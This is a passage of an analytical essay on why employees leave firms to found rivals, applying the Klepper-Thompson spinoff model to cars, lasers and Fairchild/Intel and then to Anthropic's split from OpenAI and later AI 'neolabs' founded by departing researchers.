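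In the 2009 model, better firms have more spinoffs because an unusually well-informed manager improves the firm while he is there and founds a company when he leaves. The people who put a frontier developer ahead may therefore be the ones most likely to leave. The model also implies that the parent's performance slips before the split, because the parent has been following misleading signals. Olds and Fairchild were both in decline when most of their spinoffs left. If a leading developer falls back after a walkout, its decline may therefore have begun before the staff left.

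The model's close fit to the data may be limited evidence that it is right, because Klepper and Thompson knew the patterns before they wrote the 2009 version and had already changed an assumption that gave the wrong answer. They also say that the superior performance of spinoffs is "virtually built into the model".

The two versions also differ in that spinoffs do worse than their parents on average in the 2005 model and better in the 2009 model. The 2005 paper cites car makers as evidence, because 26% of parents survived to age 20 and only 9% of spinoffs did. But this comparison favors parents, since a firm has to survive for a while before anyone can leave it to found another. Among firms that reached 20, the gap was much smaller, with about two in five parents and one in three spinoffs reaching 40. That result rests on about 23 parents and 13 spinoffs, so it doesn't settle the question.

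### Cars and lasers

The case studies are more convincing than the equations. Ransom Olds gave up control of Olds Motor Works to a wealthy investor, Samuel Smith, to finance its move into cars. He then clashed with Smith and Smith's son over whether to build larger cars and whether to work on reducing defects. The Smiths won, and in 1904 Olds had to leave. He founded a competitor, Reo. Two years later, the head of sales and the chief engineer at Olds Motor Works proposed a new four-cylinder car. The Smiths withdrew their support at the last minute, and the two men left to build it elsewhere. By 1908 Olds Motor Works was no longer a leading firm, and General Motors bought it.

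Of the 13 car spinoffs that went on to produce leading makes, nine came out of disagreements about what to build or how to run the parent firm, according to Thompson and Klepper. Because this sample includes only successes, it may overstate how common disagreement was among all 145 spinoffs. That would happen if people who leave over a good idea succeed more often than people who leave for other reasons.

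Klepper and Thompson chose one spinoff to represent each of eight types of laser. Spectra-Physics considered making its helium-neon laser smaller but decided against it. A research manager who thought the idea had more promise left with two others to found Uniphase, and their work led to hand-held scanners. Several of the other stories are similar, but in one the parent company's US president left amid tensions over compensation from its sale, and in another the founders saw a chance to serve customers the parent had dropped.

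### From Shockley to Fairchild to Intel

William Shockley, one of the inventors of the transistor, set up a semiconductor laboratory in California with backing from the businessman Arnold Beckman. The two had agreed to develop a silicon transistor, but according to SemiWiki, Shockley then decided on his own that the laboratory would work on the four-layer diode, a switch he had invented.

His staff thought this was a mistake. The diode needed a wafer of silicon with two exactly parallel faces, and workers had to diffuse impurities into both at once to precise depths. Robert Noyce, Gordon Moore and others thought this was much too difficult for a young company, according to the Electrochemical Society (2007). In an oral history held by the Computer History Museum (2013), Moore recalled another objection, that the diode had very narrow uses at best but required essentially the same technology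 as the transistor, a general-purpose device.

In the model's terms, the staff had a large disagreement and almost no influence. Seven of them, including Moore, first tried to gain influence by asking Beckman to put another manager between them and Shockley. According to SemiWiki, Beckman might well have agreed if Shockley had not won a Nobel Prize. In 1957 the seven and Noyce left and founded Fairchild Semiconductor with money from a camera and defence company. They fitted out a laboratory in five months, according to the Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor*. They delivered their first hundred transistors to IBM in August 1958, according to an excerpt in Scientific American.

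This fits the theory almost perfectly, but strategy was only part of the quarrel. Shockley had also tried to make the whole laboratory take a lie detector test, which everyone refused. Klepper and Thompson list both strategic disagreement and management conflict as causes, and nobody can say whether the eight would have left over the diodes alone if Shockley had been a better manager.

Fairchild went on to co-invent the integrated circuit, which puts many components on a single chip, and became an industry leader along with Texas Instruments. Moore, by then Fairchild's head of research, did not see the full potential of integrated circuits. In 1961 two groups of founders and senior staff left over this and set up Amelco and Signetics. Moore had left Shockley as a dissenter four years earlier, but that experience apparently didn't make him better at recognising when other dissenters were right.

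In 1968 Moore and Noyce also left Fairchild and founded Intel. They were frustrated with Fairchild's distant owner and with the company's inability to turn research into products. A year later Fairchild's head of marketing, Jerry Sanders, clashed with the chief executive, who had come from Motorola, and left to found AMD.

Intel is a weaker example than Fairchild, because its founders left mainly over how Fairchild's owner ran the company. In Klepper and Thompson's list of 13 leading chip spinoffs, management conflict appears as a cause in eight and strategic disagreement in five, with Fairchild in both groups. The model treats both causes as a gap between what a manager wants and what the firm does. The difference matters to a leading developer that hopes to keep its staff, because replacing a difficult boss is usually easier than changing the strategy.

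Intel's fame also makes leaving Fairchild look safer than it was. Many of its spinoffs failed because of weak products, bad timing or poor management, according to the Computer History Museum.

### Leaving to carry on as before

The eight who left Shockley wanted to keep making the silicon transistor, while Shockley wanted something new. This reverses the usual picture of a founder with a new idea that a conservative employer won't try. Thompson and Chen (2011), in *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology*, model both cases. A team uses technology x and is considering a switch to technology y, whose value nobody knows. If the firm stays with x, a manager who believes strongly enough in y may leave to adopt it. If the firm switches to y, a manager who disagrees strongly enough may leave and pay to set up a new company to continue with x.

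People have also left firms to continue work that the firms had abandoned. After Xerox gave up helium-cadmium lasers, some of its technical staff founded Omnichrome to keep making them. When William Durant lost control of General Motors, the bankers who took over abandoned the small car he had started at Buick, so he founded Chevrolet and built one there.

Staff who leave a developer over safety may want to adopt an approach its leadership rejects, or to continue one it has abandoned. An example of the first is researchers who want to replace the usual way of training models with a safer one that leadership thinks is unproven. But I think the more typical complaint is that the company used to be careful and has stopped, for example by cutting testing to release products sooner. People who leave for that reason want to keep the old level of caution. If that is the usual pattern, a leading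 developer is most at risk of producing a rival when it changes direction. A company that had always been reckless would have attracted fewer people who object to recklessness.

The comparison fails in one important way, because Xerox had left the helium-cadmium business and Omnichrome took nothing from it. Founders who leave an AI developer to work more cautiously may still want to build the same kind of model and sell it to the same customers, in direct competition with the parent.

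### Other reasons to found a company

Economists had three other explanations for spinoffs before Klepper and Thompson wrote.

One explanation is that employees hide their best ideas. An engineer who makes a valuable discovery may fear that her employer will take it without paying her properly, so she keeps quiet and leaves. In *Spinoffs and the Market for Ideas*, by Chatterjee and Rossi-Hansberg, workers know how good their ideas are but buyers don't, so an excellent idea sells for no more than a mediocre one, and only people with very good ideas found companies. But employers often knew about the idea. Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak offered their personal computer to Hewlett-Packard before founding Apple, and the company turned it down (*Optimal Project Rejection and New Firm Start-ups*). In *A General Theory of Employee Entrepreneurship*, Ganco, Kaul and Raffiee (2018) note growing evidence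 that employees often disclose their ideas and leave when the firm isn't interested.

Another explanation is that the employer knows about the idea but can't judge it, or fears that it would take sales from existing products. Clayton Christensen's interviews with disk drive executives fit this explanation. Leading firms built prototypes of smaller drives but dropped them when their customers showed little interest, and frustrated engineers left to make the drives themselves. Thompson and Klepper object that firms that are bad at judging ideas should be less successful, whereas spinoffs come mostly from successful firms. They also cite Andrew King and Christopher Tucci's finding that experienced disk drive firms were generally more likely to enter new markets. Still, the 2009 model includes much of this explanation, since its firms lose people because they can't recognise a good idea.

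A firm may instead reject an employee's idea because it fears losing sales. Similarly, an AI developer's leaders might reject a safety proposal because they think the researchers are wrong about the danger, or they might agree about the danger but reject the proposal because of the delay. Better evidence could end the dispute only in the first case. Internal memos from the time would show which reason applied, but resignation letters probably wouldn't.

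The remaining explanation is that employees learn how to compete. Agarwal et al. (2004) study the knowledge that spinoffs inherit from their parents, and this inheritance easily explains why good firms have good spinoffs. *Entrepreneurial Spawning* also finds that learning and networks appear important in creating venture-backed companies. But if learning were the only cause, new firms should do much the same as their parents, and the leading ones often pursue ideas that the parent rejected. Learning also can't easily explain why departures rise sharply around the time of a takeover.

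The explanations differ in what they lead us to expect:

| Explanation | Did the employer know the idea? | What the new firm does | When people leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Yes, and gave it little or no support | Something the parent rejected or abandoned | When they lose influence or the firm changes direction |
| Hidden idea | No | Something the parent had no chance to try | After a discovery |
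| Employer can't judge the idea or fears it | Yes, and rejected it | Something unfamiliar to the parent or harmful to its sales | After a rejection |
| Learning | There may be no new idea | Much the same as the parent | After learning enough to compete |

*Entrepreneurial Spillovers from Corporate R&D* (Babina and Howell, 2018) finds that when companies spend more on research, more employees leave for new ventures. Every explanation predicts this, because research gives employees more ideas to hide and more to learn, and gives managers more proposals to reject. The finding therefore doesn't help distinguish between the explanations, but it does suggest that frontier AI developers, which spend enormous sums on research, should expect many departures even if everyone agrees about safety.

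Disagreement is also not the only possible explanation for why spinoffs rise and then fall with a firm's age. *Mobilizing Social Capital Through Employee Spinoffs* (Muendler and Rauch, 2015) finds a similar curve in Brazil, where a worker's chance of leaving to join a spinoff rises and then falls with years spent at the parent firm. The paper explains this without any disagreement: colleagues gradually learn who would be good to start a company with, while workers who suit the parent well tend to stay. This curve follows the worker's time at the firm, while Klepper and Thompson's follows the firm's age, so both explanations could be right. The Brazilian explanation may apply to AI as well, since founding an AI company requires a strong team and a frontier developer is an excellent place to find one.

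A founding team may also take knowledge that one employee changing jobs could not. Ganco (2013) studied inventors in the American semiconductor industry and found that complex knowledge spreads less easily when people move to rival firms, but may still reach start-ups founded by employees. If training a frontier model depends on such complex knowledge, a spinoff may threaten the leader more than the same people would by joining an established rival.

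### Principle or opportunity

Klepper and Thompson rely on historical accounts and the founders' own testimony, and founders have good reasons to say they left on principle when they left to pursue an opportunity. Investors aren't neutral either. *Optimal Project Rejection and New Firm Start-ups* quotes the venture capitalist Don Valentine, who made his living by funding people who left, as saying that "the only reason good people leave is because they become frustrated".

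Founders' actions before they left are better evidence. The seven who went to Beckman were trying to fix the company they worked for, and Jobs and Wozniak gave Hewlett-Packard a chance to take their idea. We would not expect either from people looking for an excuse to leave. Moore's description of himself as "an accidental entrepreneur" (Lidsky and Moore, 2003) fits this behaviour, although a modest story can be flattering too. Others had openly financial complaints. Charles Sporck, Fairchild's head of production, left for National Semiconductor partly because Fairchild's owner had been stingy with stock options.

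In most cases, asking for a departing manager's real motive is probably a mistake. In the model, he leaves when Δ² reaches k, where Δ is the strength of his disagreement and k is the difficulty of starting a company, so his departure depends on both. If generous investors cut k from 20 to 5, the disagreement needed to make him leave halves, from about 4.5 to 2.2. He can be sincere about his reasons and still be someone who would have stayed if funding had been scarce. A wave of new AI companies may therefore reflect easy funding as much as growing dissent.

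A founder's motive affects whether the parent company could have prevented the split by listening, but not whether the new company competes with it. More stock options might have kept Sporck at Fairchild, but a better research strategy alone probably would not have. Similarly, an AI developer that agrees to every test its safety researchers ask for will still lose the ones who mainly wanted to own a company.

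## How Anthropic split from OpenAI and caught up

Anthropic is the strongest evidence for the argument's fourth premise, that some competitors founded by dissenters reach the frontier. Its founders left OpenAI after years of quarrels with the leadership, and a little over three years later their best model scored slightly higher than OpenAI's on Epoch AI's index. People involved still disagree about why the group left, and it is unclear whether OpenAI could have kept them.

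### Who left

Seven people decided to resign from OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic early in 2021, according to Globes, an Israeli business newspaper. Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) also describes seven former OpenAI leaders. Other accounts give larger numbers. In Keach Hagey's 2026 investigation for the Wall Street Journal, which To Vima republished, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left with "nearly a dozen" others. Harvey's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* (2026), a summary of Hagey's work, rounds this up to a dozen and puts the departure in 2021.

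The numbers are consistent if seven is the count of founders and the larger figure includes everyone who left. In that case, 12 to 14 people left, made up of the seven founders and five to seven early employees. Catherine Olsson was presumably one of those employees, because Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* names her among the departing staff but Globes does not list her as a founder. The dates differ less than they seem to, since people who resign in December may well start their new jobs in January.

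| Founder | Work at OpenAI | Post at Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice-president of research; his team launched GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Chief executive |
| Daniela Amodei | Managed engineers and recruiting; co-led the language model project | President and chair of the board |
| Tom Brown | Led the training of GPT-3 | Head of computing infrastructure |
| Jared Kaplan | Studied how performance depends on model size, data and computing power | Chief scientist |
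| Sam McCandlish | Safety researcher; early work on Codex, a coding tool | Chief architect |
| Chris Olah | Researcher from 2018 | Leads research into how models work internally |
| Jack Clark | Joined in 2016 from Bloomberg, where he was a technology journalist | Head of public benefit |

The founders were an unusually complete team. The Amodeis had managed the other five at OpenAI, and many of the seven had known each other before that. Daniela Amodei had known Kaplan and Olah since about 2011, Brown and McCandlish had shared a flat, and McCandlish and Kaplan had worked together at Stanford. She has said that knowing each other for so long helped the founders handle disagreements. All seven were still at Anthropic almost six years later.

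### Explanations for the split

The earliest account of the split is a May 2021 Financial Times report, which Matuschak quotes. Two people familiar with the split told the newspaper that it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after the company took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. They spoke before Anthropic had a product or much of a reputation to protect, though it was raising money and announced its first funding the day the report appeared.

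Karen Hao links the Microsoft deal to safety in *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*. Anthropic's founders took the possibility of AI devastating civilisation much more seriously than Sam Altman and the other executives did. Dario Amodei therefore considered Altman's lack of openness about the deal dangerous as well as dishonest. He also thought Altman told people whatever would win their agreement and left them to discover the truth too late.

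The founders were not opposed to powerful AI. In a 2022 interview, Dario Amodei described their approach at OpenAI as a bet on "scaling plus safety", or making models larger and safer at the same time. He said they came to want an organisation that made all its strategic decisions with that bet in mind. Globes reports that Olah, in a video Anthropic released, said he had long favoured a nonprofit devoted to safety research instead. If he had persuaded the others, the same resignations might not have produced a competitor to OpenAI.

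The best written evidence of a disagreement about strategy is a memo that Dario Amodei wrote in his last weeks at OpenAI. He distinguished market companies, which try to improve the world by selling useful products, from public-good companies, which do safety research and address the wider dangers and opportunities of AGI. He put OpenAI in the first group and thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. He was about to leave and had reason to present his case well, but he wrote the memo before anyone knew how the new company would do.

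A third explanation is distrust of Altman. Willison, in *Before Altman's ouster, OpenAI's board was divided and feuding*, quotes a press report from November 2023 on an earlier attempt to remove him. According to three people familiar with the attempt, the scientist who formed Anthropic and other researchers asked the board to push Altman out, and left after they failed. If this is right, the group tried to have their leader replaced before they left, as Shockley's staff did when they went to Beckman.

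Hagey describes a related confrontation in early 2020, when Altman called the Amodeis into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. Altman said he had heard it from another executive, so Daniela Amodei called in that executive, who had no idea what Altman was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis started shouting at him. The Amodeis' denial doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2023 report, because the researchers could have approached the board later in the year.

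Other grievances in Hagey's report were more about power and credit. In 2017 Elon Musk, then OpenAI's main financial backer, asked Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever for a list of what every employee had contributed. Between 10% and 20% of the 60 staff then lost their jobs, which Dario Amodei thought was needlessly cruel. When Alec Radford's research led to the GPT models, Brockman wanted to join the work, but Dario Amodei, the research director, did not want him involved at all. Daniela Amodei, who led the project with Radford, offered to step down rather than let Brockman join. Dario Amodei also felt that Altman played down his role, and he was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama and had not told him.

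Brockman traces a basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic to a conversation with Amodei in 2016. Brockman argued that AI developers should tell the whole American public what was coming, while Amodei thought they should tell the government first about sensitive matters such as the speed of progress. Brockman concluded that Amodei didn't want the public to know. A year or so later, the two men clashed over whether OpenAI could raise money by selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei considered the idea close to treason and thought about quitting.

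Hagey interviewed current and former employees of both companies, so her report is less one-sided than the founders' own accounts. But her sources were recalling events from five to ten years earlier, and by then the companies were bitter rivals preparing to sell shares. Anthropic, which markets itself as the healthy alternative to OpenAI, benefits if people believe the split was about safety, while OpenAI benefits if they believe ambitious colleagues fell out over status. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* reads Hagey's report as supporting both explanations.

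The strategic disagreement and the personal quarrels are also hard to separate. If Amodei believed that AGI might be catastrophic, it mattered for safety who controlled the language models and whether he could trust the chief executive. The Obama meeting is harder to explain as a safety concern. The strategic disagreement probably gave the group a reason to build something different, and the personal quarrels probably made staying intolerable. Klepper and Thompson found the same mixture of motives at Fairchild.

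### Whether OpenAI could have kept them

OpenAI made several concessions to Dario Amodei before he left. After Musk's exit in early 2018, Amodei agreed to stay on the condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, which Altman promised. Amodei soon learned that Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire Altman if he did a bad job, which seemed to Amodei to conflict with the promise. Altman and Brockman later reluctantly gave in to Amodei over the language project.

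In 2019 Amodei asked to become vice-president of research. Altman agreed, and told the board by email that Amodei would report directly to him and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Altman wrote, Amodei would stop denigrating projects that others wanted to bet on but he didn't believe in. The confrontation in the conference room came a few months later.

Towards the end of 2020, with a group already forming around Amodei, Altman went to Amodei's house and asked him to stay. Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Brockman.

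Sutskever gave a somewhat different account under oath in October 2025, when lawyers questioned him in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman over the company's change from a nonprofit into a commercial business. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he had written in a 2023 memo for OpenAI's independent directors that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired, and he had criticised Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. Sutskever testified that his overall sense was that the conditions were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

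Sutskever admitted that he didn't know the conditions precisely. He was also one of the two people Amodei had not wanted in charge, and he still had a financial interest in OpenAI. He may also have been thinking of an earlier round of bargaining. Harvey writes that Altman's side rejected both conditions, but Hagey reports only Amodei's terms and his departure. OpenAI did not meet the terms, whether Altman refused them or never answered. The jury in Musk's case sided with Altman and OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but that verdict doesn't settle what Altman offered Amodei in 2020.

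In the exit-voice game, Amodei had a credible exit, and Altman's visit suggests that keeping Amodei was worth a lot to OpenAI. The simple game predicts that a leader in Altman's position gives way. But giving way would probably have meant losing Brockman, a co-founder. It would also have reduced Altman's authority, because the research head would have reported to the board. Altman also had little reason to expect a formidable competitor, since a new company's chance of catching up must have looked small in 2020.

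Neither of Amodei's conditions in Hagey's report concerned tests, release dates or the Microsoft deal. The dispute may really have been about power, or he may have stopped believing Altman's promises, in which case a promise about safety would have meant little to him. A company can quietly drop an extra month of testing more easily than it can take back a position that answers only to the board. A dissenter who has seen earlier bargains fail therefore has good reason to ask for authority, even if her main concern is policy.

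Meeting both conditions might have kept Amodei for a while, and the others might have stayed with him, since they had gathered around him. It would not have removed the difference between a company that had taken $1 billion from Microsoft and one devoted 75% to the public good. If he already wanted what he described in 2022, an organisation committed to his bet from top to bottom, only control of OpenAI would have been enough. Accommodating him could probably have delayed the split, perhaps long enough to matter, but probably no terms Altman could have accepted would have prevented it.

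The case therefore only partly supports the first premise. OpenAI gave Amodei a promotion, publicity and a say over who worked on language models, but these concessions did not resolve the disagreement about what kind of company it should be.

### What the founders took with them

Kaplan and his colleagues had measured how language models improve with greater size, more training data and more computing power for training. The regularities they found, called scaling laws, let a developer use small, cheap models to estimate how good a large, expensive one will be. This is especially useful to a new company that can't afford many failed training runs. Amodei and Brown had helped develop training from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This training turns a model that merely continues text into a much better assistant.

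Hao points out that scaling laws, code generation and training from human feedback all began at OpenAI as safety projects and later brought it commercial success. So the people most worried about safety also knew how to build the company's best products. At another developer, the dissenters might mostly write policy or test finished models, and their resignations would be much less likely to create a frontier rival.

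Much of this knowledge was already public because OpenAI had published papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws. Readers of those papers would still have lacked the founders' tacit knowledge, though nobody has measured how much time that knowledge saved Anthropic. The founders may also have benefited from leaving as a team, as Ganco's findings on semiconductor inventors suggest.

OpenAI kept its trained models, code, data and computers, so Anthropic had to replace all of them. OpenAI also kept Radford and Sutskever, which limited the damage to its research. Both companies could recruit from a growing community of people worried about catastrophic risks from AI, many of them connected with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Hao writes that these recruits helped Anthropic grow and OpenAI rebuild its safety staff. OpenAI could therefore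 replace some of the safety researchers it lost, but not their experience of building its largest models.

Anthropic announced $124 million of funding on 28 May 2021, about five months after the founders left. The Financial Times called the amount a record, but it was about an eighth of what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI two years earlier.

Anthropic rents much of its computing power from larger companies. It spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025, and its 2026 share prospectus lists commitments of $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft, according to reporting quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the prospectus. These sums date from after Anthropic had caught up, so they don't measure what catching up required. Google supplies Anthropic even though the two compete at the frontier, and Microsoft does so even though it is an investor in OpenAI. Google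 and Amazon also hold shares in Anthropic, so they gain if it succeeds.

OpenAI could not have used control of computing power to stop staff from leaving to found a rival, because several larger companies owned data centres and had reasons to rent them to the new company.

### From first funding to the frontier

| Date | Event | Years since the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Anthropic announces its first funding | 0.4 |
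| March 2023 | Anthropic releases the first Claude model | 2.2 |
| Early 2024 | Claude 3 Opus passes GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index | About 3.2 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 is two points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 5.7 |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's shares begin trading | 5.9 |

Claude 3 Opus scored 126.9 on the index and GPT-4 scored 125.8. At the more recent trend of 14 points a year, that 1.1-point gap is about a month of progress, and errors in the scores could easily be larger. It is safer to say that Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI than that it was ahead.

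Anthropic had matched GPT-4's scores, but it was still about a year behind by release date, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, the same month as the first Claude. OpenAI probably had better unreleased models by then, but its best public score had not improved for a year, which made it easier to catch.

OpenAI had retaken the lead by late 2024, but parity doesn't require a permanent lead, and in September 2026 the two companies were less than two months apart. If matching the best public model is enough, Anthropic therefore reached parity about three and a quarter years after the departure. If parity also requires still contending for the top after several generations of models, it could be dated to late 2026, nearly six years after the departure.

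OpenAI's directors took Anthropic seriously even before it matched GPT-4. After they fired Altman in November 2023, they briefly discussed a merger that could have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI, Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*.

### Revenue and the share offering

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The quarterly figure was about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Much of the money came from customers who use Claude to write software. Mowshowitz still thought the quarter was weak compared with OpenAI's, since Anthropic's revenue had grown by "only" 45% in three months. The two companies' revenue is hard to compare exactly because OpenAI was still private and did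 not have to publish comparable accounts.

By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still had about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had used about $9.4 billion beyond what its customers paid. The founders of a breakaway company may need investors to promise enormous sums, but they don't have to spend most of the money if customers arrive early enough.

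Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, and another $26 billion in a private placement. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion including shares that employees and others have yet to receive, or $1.27 trillion without them, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The offering was the largest ever, exceeding the $75 billion that SpaceX initially raised in June. Anthropic was also the first of the leading model developers to list, ahead of OpenAI.

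In May 2026 OpenAI was valued at $852 billion. Anthropic's first closing price valued it at about twice that on the broader count of shares and one and a half times that on the narrower one. The comparison favours Anthropic because the figures are six months apart, in a year when AI companies' prices moved a great deal, and because OpenAI's figure comes from private investors while Anthropic's comes from the stock market. Even so, investors clearly did not regard Anthropic as a lesser version of OpenAI.

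Before the offering, when Anthropic expected to sell its shares for $70 to $78, each founder's stake was estimated to be worth $17 billion to $18 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, though the pledge isn't legally binding. This wealth is weak evidence of why they left, because nobody could have counted on it in 2020 and at least one of them would have preferred a nonprofit. But it could affect people deciding whether to leave now, because anyone at a frontier developer who is thinking about founding a company can see how much the last group made. That raises E, the value of leaving in the exit-voice game, for sincere dissenters and opportunists alike. Anthropic faces the same problem, since the offering made thousands of its employees millionaires, and many of them may soon be able to fund a new company's first months themselves.

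### What one success can show

People study Anthropic because it succeeded, so its success alone can't show how likely such groups are to reach the frontier. Suppose that 20 groups of dissenters leave AI developers to found rivals. If each has a 5% chance of reaching the frontier, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets there, even though a typical group fails. If each has a 50% chance, at least one success is almost certain. Historians would probably have a famous example to write about in either case.

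Success also leaves more evidence about founders' motives. If Anthropic had run out of money in 2022, few journalists would have asked in 2026 who had wanted Brockman off the language project, and its founders would have given fewer interviews about their principles. Similar quarrels may have preceded many departures that nobody has investigated.

Anthropic's case shows that a new company founded by a rival's former employees can reach the frontier despite the leader's accumulated data, computing power and staff. The leadership of a frontier developer therefore has good reason to take the threat of a breakaway seriously.

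The next group to leave may not have the same chance. Anthropic's founders included OpenAI's head of research and the person who had led the training of its largest model, and they left when $124 million was a record sum for such a company to raise. By 2026 Anthropic had promised more than $250 billion to just three suppliers of computing power. Later founders may raise far more at the start than Anthropic did, but they have to catch up with companies that spend far more than OpenAI did in 2021.

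## How many later breakaway labs have reached the frontier

To estimate how often breakaways like Anthropic reach the frontier, we need to count the other companies founded by researchers who left large AI developers, including those that achieved little.

Investors and journalists use *neolab* for the research-led AI companies that well-known researchers have founded since about 2023. Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that The Economist counted 29 neolabs that started within two years and had together raised $23 billion. At most ten (fewer than 35%) had released a commercial product, and only slightly more than half had published any code.

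Other counts are larger. Radical Ventures, which invests in several neolabs, counts more than 40, with $40 billion raised over three years. Leonis Capital, another investor, counts 119, with $94.3 billion raised since 2024, according to Sina Tech's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). Funding averages a little under $800 million per company in both The Economist's count and Leonis's, so the totals differ mainly because Leonis includes more companies, among them makers of robots and scientific tools.

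Some neolabs did not break away from an AI developer. Ben Spector, for example, was a doctoral student at Stanford when he set up Flapping Airplanes, which raised $180 million, according to Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*. Even the smallest of these counts is therefore too broad for the argument's fourth premise, so looking at individual companies is more useful.

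### Eight breakaways in late 2026

The table covers eight of the best-known cases. The funding figures for Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and Thinking Machines Lab come from Singh, and those for Reflection AI, Periodic Labs and Humans& come from Mint. The figure for Ineffable Intelligence comes from in.gr's *Στελέχη των Big Tech «φεύγουν» και ιδρύουν startups* (2026), the one for AMI Labs from EDB's *AI godfather raises S$1.3 billion for startup*, and the one for Discovery Loop from CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*. Some of the companies may have raised more than the table shows.

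| Company | Parent and best-known founder | Started | Raised | Stated aim or reason for leaving | Frontier model by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever | June 2024 | $8 billion | Build a safe superintelligence and nothing else | No |
| Reflection AI | Google DeepMind, researchers from the AlphaGo team | 2024 | $2 billion | Build an open model | No |
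| Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI, Mira Murati | February 2025 | $2 billion | Murati wanted time for her own exploration | No, but it has released two weaker models |
| Periodic Labs | OpenAI, William Fedus | September 2025 | $300 million | Automate scientific research | No |
| Humans& | xAI, Eric Zelikman | 2025 | $480 million | Build AI that helps people collaborate | No |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Google DeepMind, David Silver | November 2025 | $1.1 billion | Build AI that learns from experience, not from human knowledge | No |
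| AMI Labs | Meta, Yann LeCun | Early 2026 | $1.03 billion | Build models that learn how the physical world behaves | No |
| Discovery Loop | Google, Jeff Dean | August 2026 | $1.2 billion | Automate experiments, beginning with AI research | No |

SSI has the most money of the later breakaway labs but has shown the least publicly. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that it still had no product in July 2026. That month the chip maker Nvidia invested a reported $5 billion, and SSI expects this to increase its computing power tenfold within a year. Sutskever said, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up" (Verdict, *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture*), which suggests that SSI had not yet tried its ideas at large scale. Nvidia invested after an unusual look at SSI's research, which is some evidence that the research is good,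 but it also had a commercial reason to invest because it sells the chips SSI will use.

Investors already value SSI as if it had reached the frontier. In *The Neolab Wild West*, Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues (2026) put the combined private valuation of AI research labs at about $1.68 trillion, with 93.6% of it in companies they call frontier generalists. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and SSI account for almost all of that share. SSI had no model that outsiders could test, so calling it a frontier company reflects what investors hope for.

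Thinking Machines can be compared directly with the leaders. Its first product, Tinker, helps customers adapt existing open models. On 15 July 2026 it released Inkling, a model it had trained from scratch, with 975 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). According to *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026), the company admitted that Inkling was not the best model available and presented it as a model for firms to adapt to their own needs.

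In November, Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Small, which scored 31 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, far above the company's earlier models, according to ANI's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65 on that index the same month. A larger Inkling 2 might do better, but it would have to score 34 points higher than Inkling 2 Small to match Fable 5.2.

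Discovery Loop had 43 staff in December 2026. It said it had run more than 5,000 automated cycles in which AI agents improve its models and infrastructure, and that its people were at least ten times as productive as those in other organisations Dean knew. It published no data behind the productivity claim and gave no release date, according to Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026). If AI can speed up AI research as much as Dean hopes, a small company could catch up unusually fast. But larger developers are also automating their research, and they have far more chips.

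### Safety, research direction or opportunity

The argument is about people who leave because a leader has overruled them, and Sutskever is the clearest example among the eight. He left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman. Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?* attributes his resignation to disagreement with OpenAI's commercial direction. The company he founded fits that explanation, since it promised to put safety ahead of capability and to sell nothing while developing its AI.

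Jan Leike, who had led a safety team with Sutskever, also left in May 2024, and said publicly that OpenAI's safety culture had not kept up with its products. He joined Anthropic. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) finds that OpenAI's most safety-focused researchers tend to move there. Dissenters today can join an existing rival that claims to share their concerns, an option Anthropic's founders did not have in 2020. Anthropic's success may therefore have made later safety dissenters less likely to found their own companies.

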